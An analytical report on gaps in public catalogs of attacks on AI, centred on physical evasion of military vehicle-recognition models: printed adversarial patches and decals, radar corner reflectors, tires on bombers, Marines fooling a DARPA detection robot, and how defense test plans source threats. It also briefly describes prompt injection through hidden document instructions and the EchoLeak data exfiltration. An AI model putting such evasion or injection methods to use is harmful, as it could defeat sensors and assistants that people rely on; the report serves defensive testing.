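All target recognition still has the basic structure of detecting an object, characterizing it and classifying it, according to Masarik et al. (2022). Where detection still relies on contrast, the old ways of hiding a vehicle should work much as before, because a vehicle that doesn't stand out from the ground never reaches the classifier, whether that is a set of templates or a neural network.

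Armies also continue to teach the same skills. The Army manual quoted at the start dates from August 1999, two months after the war in Kosovo ended. Its 2010 replacement, *ATTP 3-34.39* (CIE Hub), has the same purpose and repeats the warning about an enemy's ability to detect friendly forces. Camouflage materials have had to work against more kinds of sensor. JED's *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2022) quotes the Swedish defense company Saab as saying that all comparable armies now have sensors in every part of the spectrum. Saab has a commercial interest in that claim, but a net that hides a truck only from the eye is of little use against radar.

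The classifier has changed much more. A template matcher fails when too many pixels differ from the stored picture, and analysts in the 1990s could see which picture it had matched. A neural network learns which features separate one vehicle from another, and a person might not think to disguise them. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) proposes a correction meant to stop networks from relying on the ground around a target. In a test on vehicle variants, the correction raised accuracy on one variant by about 7.5 percentage points. If a network relies on the ground, moving a truck onto different ground might work better than covering it with a camouflage net, even if the net would have defeated a template matcher.

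Networks can also handle changes that caused errors in older systems. The network in *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reached 98.36% accuracy on differently equipped BMP-2 infantry vehicles and T-72 tanks. Its accuracy stayed above 94% when trained at 17° and tested at 30°. These figures are not directly comparable with the 85% for the tank with fuel drums, because the vehicles and test rules differ, and the older software could return "unknown".

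Newer tests are broader but rely on the same older images. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) covers nine operating conditions, including hidden parts and a changed scene. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) still uses MSTAR and simulates noise as earlier researchers did. Both papers test variations that could occur by chance. An enemy who knows something about the network can look for the changes that reduce its accuracy most, but research on such attacks is separate and more recent.

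A red team can use records from before deep learning to list enemy methods such as nets, false outlines, heat screens, jammers and wooden tanks. The success rates in those records don't transfer, because they depend on the software, the sensor and the terrain.

### Was it machine learning?

The two catalogs cover little, if any, of this literature, since ATLAS has no case study of a military sensor and NIST mentions radar and infrared images only in passing. An obvious defense of this gap is that the old systems weren't machine learning in the catalogs' sense, so methods for deceiving them belonged in camouflage manuals.

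Some target recognition software was already trained on data in the 1990s. Novak and colleagues trained their classifier by averaging example images, and their discriminator also relied on training data. In 2001, Jones and Bhanu listed neural networks among the main approaches to target recognition, but noted that the networks had trouble with varied targets when training images were scarce. NIST includes attacks on security software from as early as 2006, well before deep learning became dominant. If a simple spam or malware detector counts as machine learning, a trained target classifier from the 1990s should too.

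A better defense is that nobody in these examples attacked a model. The fuel drums were ordinary equipment, and the decoys in Kosovo fooled people. By that standard, neither the MSTAR tests nor the air war would qualify as an ATLAS case study, although a decoy that fooled a trained classifier in combat would. But MITRE has not applied the standard strictly to computer intrusions, since it accepted the malicious PyTorch package and the LAMEHUG malware, neither of which was an attack on a model.

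## Open evidence of attacks on today's military recognition systems

Researchers have published attacks on neural networks that detect vehicles in aerial or radar images. Officials and journalists have described disguises that fooled, or may have fooled, military recognition software. ATLAS contains none of these cases, although all are public. The researchers' experiments use public models and often civilian cars, so they are evidence about the kind of software armies use, not about any particular weapon.

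### Printed patches seen from above

An *adversarial patch* is a pattern that an attacker computes and prints to make a model miss or misread whatever carries it. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, after training it on a public set of overhead car pictures called COWC. They had full access to the model. Their software kept adjusting the pattern to lower the detector's confidence that an object was there, with penalties for abrupt color changes and for colors that a printer can't reproduce. They made one patch for the roof of a car and a set of strips for the ground around it, and first tested both by pasting them into images:

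| Pattern | Average fall in confidence | Average precision (56.2% with no patch) |
|---|---|---|
| Roof, optimized | 72.6% | 6.0% |
| Roof, random | 29.1% | 20.0% |
| Ground, optimized | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Ground, random | 20.7% | 27.3% |

Average precision combines how many vehicles a detector finds with how often its detections are right. Woo and Lee attribute the drop in performance mainly to the optimized patterns. Their confidence figures support this, but a random pattern on the roof, which requires no knowledge of the detector, accounted for 36 of the 50 points of lost average precision. They also conclude that training the patches on simulated fog, rain and snow weakened them. The confidence figures support this too, but the weather-trained patches lowered average precision more than the patches trained without simulated weather in every comparison.

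The physical test used paper patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 meters on car roofs, filmed from a building at about 40 meters and from a drone at about 60 meters. In the footage from the building, confidence scores fell to between 20% and 34% of normal for cars with a roof patch, and to 43% and 75% for cars surrounded by strips. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips did worse outdoors because small placement errors and changes in viewpoint shift them relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. In the drone footage, scores for cars with roof patches fell to 21%, 51% and 75% of normal, depending on the car and the light.

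These averages don't measure how many cars the detector missed. Suppose a car normally scores 0.9 and the detector reports anything above 0.5. A patch that leaves 34% of the score hides the car, but one that leaves 75% doesn't.

The physical results may also come from an earlier paper. Woo and Lee describe the filming as their own, but the heading of their results table cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, who had put patches on and near cars and tested them against an overhead detector. If the results are from that paper, the two publications report only one experiment.

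Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, had much less success. They designed a two-meter decal for the flat top of a vehicle and tested it in simulation on three vehicles they had not used to design it. Their targets included detectors, which draw a box around each vehicle, and segmentation models, which label every pixel.

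The main limit on such a decal is how much of it the camera can see. Shrestha and colleagues express this as

*ρ = R · g / s*

where *R* is the number of printed cells along one side, *s* is the length of that side, and *g* is the width of ground that one camera pixel covers. With 256 cells, two meters and 5.6 centimeters, *ρ* is about 7.2, so each camera pixel blends about seven cells in each direction. The camera records the whole decal as roughly 36 by 36 pixels. At twice the height, the same camera would record it as 18 by 18.

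The effect on one segmentation model, SegFormer-B0, was large. This table shows how often the decal worked on vehicles that the model had found without it:

| Height, camera almost overhead | Success | Angle from vertical, all heights | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% | 0–10° | 29% |
| 30–40 m | 18% | 30–40° | 7% |
| 40–50 m | 7% | 50–60° | 1% |
| 50–63 m | 4% | 60–70° | 0% |

These heights apply only to the simulated camera. A longer lens would capture more of the pattern from higher up, which would help both the attacker and the drone's operator.

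On each of the four detectors, the decal succeeded at most 2.6 percentage points more often than a control decal of the same size. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that between half and nine tenths of the apparent success against detectors came from the presence of any object on the vehicle. Even on SegFormer-B0, a plain gray square worked 8.2% of the time, compared with 12.7% for the printable decal.

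With no limits on color, a decal computed for a single image erased 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered, while one that had to work on every vehicle and from every height erased 6.5%. Requiring the second decal to be printable as well reduced that to 3.0%. A picture of a vanished vehicle may therefore show a pattern that works on only one photograph, which would be of little use for hiding a real truck.

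Shrestha and colleagues also printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles, and took 24 pairs of photographs with and without it. It failed in all 21 pairs that matched the simulated heights. A decal with a true success rate of 13.3% would have a 5% chance of failing in 21 independent trials, since (1 − 0.133)²¹ ≈ 0.05. The simulated rate was 12.1%, so the photographs can't rule it out. The pairs also came from only seven poses, so they weren't 21 independent trials. The researchers tested the photographs only on RetinaNet, a detector that the decal had barely affected in simulation.

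Earlier studies found similar problems with distance. As Shrestha and colleagues recount, den Hollander and colleagues reported in 2020 that patches meant to hide vehicles from an aerial detector worked less well from farther away. In 2022 Hartnett and colleagues tested printed patches against overhead detectors and concluded that the real threat might be lower than earlier work had suggested.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the research organization RAND, found that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply. The researchers explain that attackers need to know a lot about the model and that many of the proposed ways of delivering the attacks aren't feasible. Cheaper methods that don't involve computing a pattern are often more practical and effective.

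The second reason is stronger than the first. In one of their experiments, an attacker with full knowledge of an image classifier cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and an attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18%. The experiment used small everyday pictures and altered them digitally, so it shows little about trucks, but it suggests that keeping attackers ignorant of a model may not protect it much. Getting the pattern in front of the sensor is harder. An enemy who could alter the digital images would already be inside the military's network and could do more harm there.

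Zhang and colleagues also recommend combining sensors, because a printed pattern that fools a camera may not affect a radar. But they studied only how to hide real targets and left decoys for later work, so their reassurance doesn't cover fake targets.

### Reflectors against radar

An attacker can target a radar recognition system with *corner reflectors*, sets of metal plates that send radar waves back toward their source and appear as bright points in the image. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated reflectors on and around a target to find positions that would make a neural network misidentify it. In earlier simulations, the attacker knew the radar's direction and could aim each reflector at it. Lemeire and colleagues didn't assume this, because an army on the ground usually won't know what direction the next radar satellite or aircraft will image the target from.

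The researchers modeled how each reflector's echo changes with the viewing angle, then processed the combined signal into a radar image. Their software searched for an arrangement of reflectors that worked over a range of angles. With four reflectors and full access to AConvNet, a network built to recognize targets in radar images, the attack had a fooling rate of 69.1%.

This experiment was simulated, as were the earlier ones. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on a radar system of this type and that the literature contains no complete test in flight, though they can speak only for published work. The 69.1% is therefore a calculation of what reflectors would do, and wind, uneven ground or badly placed reflectors could reduce it.

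Radar images are hard for people to read, so they rely more on software, and an attacker has less need to make changes inconspicuous. Four metal reflectors beside a tank would look odd in a photograph, but a radar analyst might see only a few more bright points.

### What GARD concluded

DARPA funded research on defenses against such attacks through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program. DARPA's public summary, *GARD*, describes APRICOT, a data set of physical patches, and software for testing defenses. The summary gives no success rates and does not assess how dangerous physical attacks are.

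The closest thing to a conclusion is a statement by Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office in charge of GARD. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), he said that the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and noise added to data. DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office, which could adapt them for military use, and the program was due to end that fiscal year. Turek gave no figures, and even state-of-the-art defenses can fail often. The program's own budget documents described existing defenses as brittle.

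A year later, DARPA program manager Bastian (2025) told prospective contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that adversarial AI attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that most academic work ignores attacks that are physically possible. DARPA adds that researchers usually test under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. The two officials' statements are compatible, since Turek was describing defenses that researchers had built, while Bastian was saying that nobody had shown what the attacks would do to equipment in the field.

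MITRE was one of the five organizations whose researchers produced the public tools and data from GARD, a military program about fooling image recognition. One public result was APRICOT, a collection of physical patches. MITRE's own catalog, ATLAS, doesn't include APRICOT and has only two Exercises that depend on an object in front of a camera. Secrecy can't explain APRICOT's absence, because the collection is public.

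### Tires on Russian bombers

In August 2023 a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base with car tires on its wings and fuselage. Business Insider reported that some observers thought the tires were meant to confuse weapons that compare a target with a stored image, while others thought they were shields.

Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, mentioned the tires Russia puts on aircraft at *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, a public CSIS discussion in Washington on September 13, 2024. She said "a lot of computer vision models" have difficulty recognizing a plane with tires on its wings (The Defense Post, 2024). The War Zone presented her remark as confirmation by the US military in the headline of its article *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*.

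That is a generous reading. Moore's command is responsible mainly for the Middle East, and the quoted remark is a general statement about computer vision models. She didn't identify a weapon that missed or give a failure rate, though she may have had access to such information.

It is also unclear whether the tires were a defense against a learned model. RBC-Ukraine gives the example of the Storm Shadow cruise missile, whose seeker matches a thermal image of the target with a reference. This comparison does not require a neural network, so if the tires prevented a match by changing the aircraft's outline or heat pattern, they would be traditional camouflage rather than an attack on machine learning.

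Defense Express, a Ukrainian outlet quoted by RBC-Ukraine, doubts that covering aircraft with tires works for long. It argues that a network might miss a covered aircraft at first but can learn to recognize one. It also notes that Tu-22M3 bombers at Olenya air base were hit even though all the Tu-22M3s there had tires on them. The retraining argument is good, and Zhang and colleagues similarly expect that defenders can often update a model easily once they have noticed an attack. The hits are weaker evidence, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates, or that a person steers, can destroy a bomber without recognizing it. And if every bomber was covered, there were no uncovered ones to compare the damage with.

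### Decoys and drones in Ukraine

Reports of decoys in this war raise the same question about what the decoys fooled. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2024 talk, Scharre said that both sides used drones heavily but that people piloted most of them remotely. A decoy that attracts a remotely piloted drone has fooled its pilot, as the wooden tanks in Kosovo fooled aircrews.

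This may have changed since 2024. A remotely piloted drone depends entirely on its radio link, so both sides have a reason to let drones recognize targets themselves. Bastian's slides include a drone that identified a target and then attacked it autonomously. But a report of a decoy in Ukraine is evidence about machine learning only if it makes clear what guided the weapon. To help estimate risk, it would also have to show how often the weapon targeted the decoy instead of a real vehicle.

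### Eight Marines and a robot

Scharre, a former Pentagon analyst, also describes the clearest case of people fooling a military recognition model in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. Most retellings are based on one excerpt. The system came from Squad X, a DARPA program to improve a squad's awareness of its surroundings, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

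Engineers spent six days training the robot to detect people, using a team of Marines as examples. They then put it in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight Marines tried to reach and touch it without being detected. Business Insider describes how five of them did it. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two giggled under a cardboard box, and one walked along behind fir branches.

Here the target was certainly a learned model, and the test had a clear criterion, whether a Marine reached the robot. It also covered a realistic distance for a ground sensor. But the account is second-hand. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* points out that the excerpt quotes someone it calls only "Phil". The retellings don't include how reliably the robot detected undisguised Marines who walked up to it, so it is hard to tell how much of the result came from the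 disguises and how much from a weak detector.

The model probably failed because it had learned what walking Marines look like and its training data had no examples of somersaults or moving boxes. A few days of training on those might have fixed the problem, although the Marines could presumably have found other ways to fool it. They did not need gradients, access to the model or a printer. This supports RAND's view that simple methods often work better, and it resembles what the phishing logs showed about criminals.

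Whether the Marines' trial counts as a demonstrated attack depends on definitions. Two years after the book appeared, Bastian said that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial AI attacks in operational settings. He could reasonably discount the Marines' success because it happened in training. He could also discount it because he doesn't regard a cardboard box as an adversarial AI attack, but that definition would exclude much of what an enemy is likely to try.

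### Which cases could enter ATLAS

MITRE's definitions leave room for judgment, but they would allow most of these cases. The last column of this table gives the highest maturity that each could support on its own evidence:

| Case | Was the target a learned model? | Was the effect measured? | Type of record | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patches (Woo and Lee) | Yes | Loss of confidence only | Exercise | Demonstrated |
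| Vehicle decals (Shrestha and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, mostly in simulation | Exercise | Feasible |
| Radar reflectors (Lemeire and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, in simulation | Exercise | Feasible |
| The Marines' trial | Yes | Roughly | Exercise | Demonstrated |
| Tires on bombers | Unknown | No | Incident, if the target used AI | Realized, if the target used AI |

The Marines' trial is the strongest candidate for a catalog entry. MITRE could fill in the actor, the target and the steps from Scharre's book. The thin sourcing wouldn't rule it out, since some existing records have no references.

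It is less clear whether the patches qualify as Demonstrated, which requires a realistic system. Woo and Lee trained their own detector rather than attacking a product in use, but they tested it on footage of real cars, and MITRE has previously accepted an Exercise against a publicly available detector. The two simulated attacks would fit better as research support for a technique than as case studies.

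The lack of a measured effect wouldn't stop MITRE from listing the tires as an Incident, because it has listed failed attempts that way. Uncertain intent might not stop it either, as the phishing case shows. But in the phishing case, the researchers knew which detector had examined the pages. It is only a guess that the tires had an AI target at all, so MITRE would be right to wait before listing them.

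The maturity of evasion in general is already Realized, so these records would not change it, but the steps they describe would be useful. An engineer who opened the evasion page would find examples of a disguised soldier and a patched car alongside the fraudsters' virtual camera.

### Missing for different reasons

Den Hollander's patches have been public since 2020 and Scharre's account of the Marines' trial since 2023, so secrecy doesn't explain why the experiments and the trial are missing from ATLAS. Either nobody submitted them or MITRE chose not to publish them, and the catalog doesn't show which. The first is quite possible, since the altered phishing logos apparently reached the catalog only because an outsider sent them in. A defense red team could submit the Marines' trial without revealing anything about its own work.

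The photographs of the tires and Moore's remark are public, but the people who know which seekers the tires confused, if any, work for armed forces and missile makers. The Marines' test data and any military versions of the GARD tools are probably restricted in the same way. More submissions to MITRE wouldn't make this information public.

Some evidence is missing because, as far as anyone outside government can tell, nobody has produced it. No published test has involved flying a radar over reflectors arranged to fool a network. Researchers have tested the printed decals only in a small trial on model vehicles, although a better test wouldn't require secret information. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that about 100 usable pairs of photographs, taken with a fixed rig, would be enough to distinguish their simulated success rate from zero.

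## Which threat evidence defense test plans use

Gaps in ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy can distort a defense red team's plans only if the team takes its attacks from those catalogs. No public study has measured how often teams do this or how much it changes their tests. Weapons test plans are rarely public, so the evidence is mainly the rules planners must follow and briefings on how well those rules work.

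### Rules for operational and live-fire tests

An operational test has trained users operate a system under realistic conditions. A live-fire test examines how well the system survives attack and, if it's a weapon, how well it defeats its targets. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general rules for both. Planners have to use the latest knowledge from US intelligence agencies and expose the system to the full range of threats it is likely to meet in service. The instruction's list of threats includes "AI-based threats", which seems to mean enemy weapons that use AI, not ways of fooling American AI.

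Two Department of Defense manuals that took effect on the same day give the details. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024) covers survivability and lethality, and live-fire testers of AI must follow it too.

| | AI manual (5000.101) | Survivability manual (5000.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Cites ATLAS or NIST AI 100-2 | No | No |
| Requires intelligence on the threat | Only through other rules it refers to | Yes |
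| Attacks on AI it names | Data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, extraction | Data poisoning |
| Names camouflage | No | No, but it covers the enemy's "signature management" |
| Names decoys | No | Only as a defense of the system under test |

The attacks in the AI manual resemble NIST's main families, but the manual gives no steps for carrying them out. Its glossary defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information or features from data, which is an ordinary task rather than an attack. Interrogation, defined as querying a system for information, is closer to NIST's model extraction. A team that has to test for "extraction" will need another source, such as ATLAS's worked examples, to learn what an attacker would do.

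The survivability manual gives much more detail on where threats should come from. Operational testers must represent the enemy's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action". A working group asks intelligence organizations to analyze the threats to the particular system. It also helps prepare a *mission-based risk assessment*, which identifies the attacks that could stop the system from doing its job. This assessment must draw on intelligence products, and the test team updates it for every major acquisition decision. If the intelligence lacks details of specific enemy equipment, the team should consider families of threats instead. In cyber testing, commercial threat information can serve only as "cueing", meaning a lead to take to the intelligence agencies.

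The manual addresses camouflage indirectly, by requiring testers of a weapon to assess how the enemy's defenses and "signature management" reduce the weapon's effect. Signature management means controlling what sensors can pick up, so it should include a net over a truck. The requirement concerns lethality, so it clearly applies to an armed drone, but less clearly to an unarmed one that only looks for trucks. The general rule on realistic threats and targets might still lead a careful planner to run the same test. The manual explicitly requires detection tests only for laser weapons, whose testers must measure how well the weapon detects and identifies realistic targets against background clutter.

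### Developmental tests

Developmental tests come earlier, while engineers can still change the design. Testers usually try a system at selected points, such as three heights and three angles, and estimate its performance in between. This works when performance changes smoothly, but a machine-learning model can succeed at two neighboring points and fail between them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends red teaming for this reason, which doesn't depend on any particular enemy. It advises testers to measure worst-case performance separately with a series of tests, using each result to choose the next test.

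A search like this doesn't need a list of known attacks, so ATLAS may have little influence on it. But someone has to decide what the search can vary, and if that is only height, angle and brightness, it won't find that a net hides the truck.

The guidebook also refers testers to two NIST documents on risk, AI 100-1 and AI 600-1. AI 100-1 is a framework for managing risk and is separate from AI 100-2, the attack taxonomy. For autonomous weapons, the guidebook cites a Pentagon directive that requires test plans to cover realistic conditions, including "possible adversarial action". That phrase could include camouflage, but the planner would have to think of including it.

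The guidebook leaves cyber risks specific to AI to a separate cyber-testing guidebook. The third version of that guidebook came out in June 2025, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center for cybersecurity. The Department of Defense lists examining current threat assessments as one of six steps in planning developmental cyber tests.

The Pentagon continues to cover the subject in separate documents. In July 2025 it issued the second version of its *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), and that September it completed a guidebook on testing autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025). Such divided guidance could easily omit a truck covered with netting, because the netting isn't a cyberattack and a team measuring ordinary performance may not think of it.

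### Threat reports and their limits

The main intelligence document for a weapons program is the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report, or VOLT. According to *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT)* on AcqNotes, an unofficial site about defense purchasing, the armed services and other parts of the Pentagon write these reports. The Defense Intelligence Agency validates those for the largest programs, and the service or agency concerned validates the rest. A program overseen by the testing office DOT&E needs a report specific to its system, unless both DOT&E and the official who approves the program's milestones waive it. For other programs, that official alone can waive the report.

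The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* also lists validated threat reports among the documents that programs under oversight must submit unless they get a waiver. It relies on an older instruction whose operational-testing rules the Pentagon replaced in December 2024, so the details may have changed. If the basic arrangement is still in place, a large missile program will probably have a report on the specific threats it faces, while a small drone program may have to use more general information.

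A realistic test requires surrogates, which are stand-ins for the enemy's equipment, as well as a threat report. According to DOT&E, missing surrogates limit how well the Pentagon can represent a modern threat environment and affect all its assessments of electronic-warfare systems. Camouflage should be easier to imitate than a radar jammer if testers know what the enemy's nets are made of.

Testers also can't learn from a threat report what a net will do to a particular model. DARPA's SABER program is meant to help by building a red team for AI-enabled battlefield systems. Its stated rationale is the lack of practical demonstrations in operational settings, which Bastian, its manager, described to contractors. If he was right, neither ATLAS nor intelligence reports could have supplied the missing evidence, because somebody had to run the tests first.

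### Why planners might default to the catalogs

The argument that ATLAS brings civilian threats into defense testing begins with how convenient ATLAS is to use. It is free and lists attacks step by step, and because it is unclassified, a government tester can discuss it with a contractor who has no security clearance. The AI manual requires tests of poisoning and evasion but doesn't explain how to run them, so a team with little time will probably use whatever examples are easiest to find.

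MITRE encourages this use of ATLAS. MITRE (2026) calls it "the definitive knowledge base" for attacks on AI-enabled systems, which could lead a planner to think that an attack missing from it hardly matters. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), bases a method for choosing security controls on ATLAS and NIST standards. If a program chooses its defenses this way and then tests only those defenses, any gap in ATLAS will appear in both the design and the test.

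The Pentagon already uses public catalogs in ordinary cybersecurity. The survivability manual requires tools that scan for software flaws to check for at least those in the public National Vulnerability Database. The Department of the Air Force's *The Cyber Cake* (2025) makes MITRE's ATT&CK one layer of its cybersecurity plan. Neither document uses ATLAS this way, but a tester used to starting from a public list of software flaws may well look for a similar list for AI.

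A handout from a 2025 conference of AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, shows how this could narrow people's thinking. Just before reviewing ATLAS, the speaker listed threats: employees, contractors or suppliers working for a foreign state; phishing, poisoning and supply-chain attacks; and malware in large public data sets. These are real concerns for an armed force, but none involves changing a sensor's input.

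Programs may also copy a narrow list of attacks from older test plans. Standard (2021), in slides on cyber testing, complained that programs copy and paste old documents without enough thought at the start. If one program takes its AI attacks from ATLAS, the next may reuse them without checking whether they fit.

These documents show how the catalogs could shape defense tests, but none shows that the catalogs shaped an actual test plan. Teams can also test more than the required minimum. The AI manual limits the damage by excluding generative AI, so most of the recent growth of ATLAS has little bearing on the systems the manual covers.

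### Does intelligence fill the gap?

On paper, the Pentagon's rules require testers to start from intelligence about the enemy, represent its validated courses of action and update the risk assessment as threats change. Testers can use commercial reporting only to support that intelligence. If intelligence officers know that the enemy covers its trucks with nets, the nets belong in the test even if ATLAS doesn't list them. The same rules apply to secret programs, whose testers may have access to evidence that no public catalog could contain.

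Armed forces also knew about camouflage before there were catalogs of AI attacks. Their existing trials of nets and decoys could supply the test conditions, whether or not anyone calls those tests adversarial machine learning. This argument is strong for a large weapons program with a good threat report.

Officials and industry groups have described problems with threat intelligence in practice, though mostly for cybersecurity and before the current manuals. NDIA's *CSE Support to Future and Legacy DoD Systems* (2021), a briefing for a defense industry association, called cyber threat intelligence "disjointed and insufficient" for justifying program managers' plans, and reported that nobody was combining classified intelligence on newly found flaws and enemy advances with public information about the components inside weapons. Standard wrote the same month that the intelligence agencies lagged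 in describing cyber threats and that sharing the details with industry was hard, though she also mentioned active efforts to improve this support.

*Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyberattack Resilient Systems* (2022), from the systems engineering research center SERC, reported that programs had historically not analyzed cyber threats the way they analyzed other threats. Programs also usually didn't have to test their security controls against a realistic attacker.

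The 2024 manuals may have fixed some of these problems. But if intelligence agencies struggled to describe hacking despite decades of incidents, they may also struggle to describe attacks on recognition models. The survivability manual gives AI only two short entries in a table, one on attacks such as data poisoning and the other on altered analytics. A planner could satisfy both without testing whether a model can recognize a truck under a net.

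### When civilian threats are the right ones

Armed forces now buy some of the same models as banks and software companies. The AFCEA handout lists the Pentagon's chief AI office as a customer of both Anthropic's Claude Gov and xAI's Grok for Government. Claude Gov's users also included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the contractor Palantir, on classified networks. A military assistant that reads documents may be misled by hidden instructions in them if the commercial version of its model can be.

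The civilian focus of ATLAS is an advantage for these systems. The AI manual excludes generative AI, so it gives a team testing a military chatbot no procedures to follow, while ATLAS has dozens of relevant cases. Many weapons also depend indirectly on civilian software. A contractor that trains a vehicle classifier with PyTorch has to worry about malicious packages as much as a bank does.

A military may face different attackers than a company that buys the same model. EchoLeak worked because an outsider could email a Copilot user and get data back through the internet. Both steps would be much harder on a closed military network, although a planted instruction might still arrive in a document that somebody copied from outside. A foreign intelligence service might also spend years getting an employee into the right office, which few criminals would do. Evidence from incidents like EchoLeak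 is also little help against an enemy who changes what a drone's camera picks up.

### A drone that classifies vehicles

Suppose a contractor builds a drone that uses ordinary and infrared cameras to label each vehicle on a road as a military truck, a tank or a civilian vehicle. The contractor started with a public image model and trained it further on its own pictures. The test team has 100 hours.

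A team that uses only ATLAS would probably drop prompt injection, since the drone has no language model, but it would still find reasonable tests there. Based on the PyTorch case, it could try slipping a malicious package into the contractor's software, and based on the Hugging Face case, it could replace the public model with a tampered one. It would also poison some training pictures, copy the model by querying it (as an enemy with a captured drone might), and print a computed patch, as MITRE's red team did against face identification.

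The older record of camouflage and decoys adds nets, heat screens, false outlines, wooden or inflatable vehicles, and parking beside trees and buildings. Finally, suppose a threat assessment reports that the enemy has nets that work against both cameras, puts out one inflatable decoy for every three trucks, and hides its trucks under trees by day. It finds no sign that the enemy has access to the contractor. All the hours in this table are invented:

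| Test | ATLAS alone | With the older record and the threat assessment | Same, but with an enemy agent at the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious package or replaced model | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| Poisoned training pictures | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| Copying the model through queries | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Printed patch | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Nets, heat screens and false outlines | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Decoys | 0 | 20 | 10 |
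| Parking beside trees and buildings | 0 | 10 | 5 |

A simple measure of skew is the share of testing time that would have to move to turn one plan into the other:

*skew = ½ · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|*

Here *aᵢ* is the share of time that the plan under review gives to test *i*, and *bᵢ* is the share in the comparison plan. The sum counts each hour moved between tests twice, once for the test that loses it and once for the test that gains it, so the formula halves the sum. The skew between the first two plans is 60%. If intelligence officers discover an enemy agent at the contractor, the software and training data deserve more attention, and the skew falls to 35%. The ATLAS plan is the same in both cases, so its skew depends on the enemy as well as on the catalog.

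The choice of attacks also affects what the team measures. Under the AI manual, test strategies must include measures such as precision and recall. Recall is the share of real trucks that the drone finds, and precision is the share of its reported trucks that are real. Suppose the drone normally finds 90 of 100 trucks and reports ten other objects as trucks, so both figures are 90%. If nets reduce the number of trucks it finds to 45, recall falls to 45% and precision to 82%. If the enemy uses decoys instead of nets and the drone mistakes 30 of them for trucks, precision falls to 69% but recall stays at 90%, so a team that counted only missed trucks would not detect the decoys' effect.

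The team should also record how much its attackers know. Under the AI manual, testers have access to the training data and the trained model, so they can compute a stronger patch than most enemies could. They could then make a second patch using only a stand-in model, as an outsider would have to. Nets require no knowledge of the model, so testers can try them from the start. The sequential method works well here because if a net hides a truck in one test, testers can reuse it in the next with the drone at another height or the truck on different ground.

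### Evidence that would settle the question

A reviewer with the right clearances could take a sample of test plans and trace each attack to its source, such as ATLAS, a threat report, an earlier plan or a tester's own idea. The reviewer could then measure how far the mix of attacks differs from the program's threat assessment and publish only the totals, without naming any weapon or attack.

If the catalogs set the default, many attacks in test plans should trace back to ATLAS, and plans should change after MITRE adds techniques. Programs that received a waiver for their threat report should also show more skew than programs with their own report. If intelligence already corrects the gaps, plans backed by a good threat report should show little skew, and the nets and decoys in them should trace back to that report. If civilian threats fit military systems because the products are the same,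 plans for military chatbots should match their threat assessments fairly well, while plans for sensors might not.

An experiment could test more directly whether the catalogs' gaps affect test plans. Several teams would plan tests of the same drone, half using only the public catalogs and half also using the threat assessment. If the plans were much the same, the catalogs' gaps would matter little for that drone, unless the threat assessment also had gaps. To check for those, testers would have to try attacks that neither source mentions and see which ones work.
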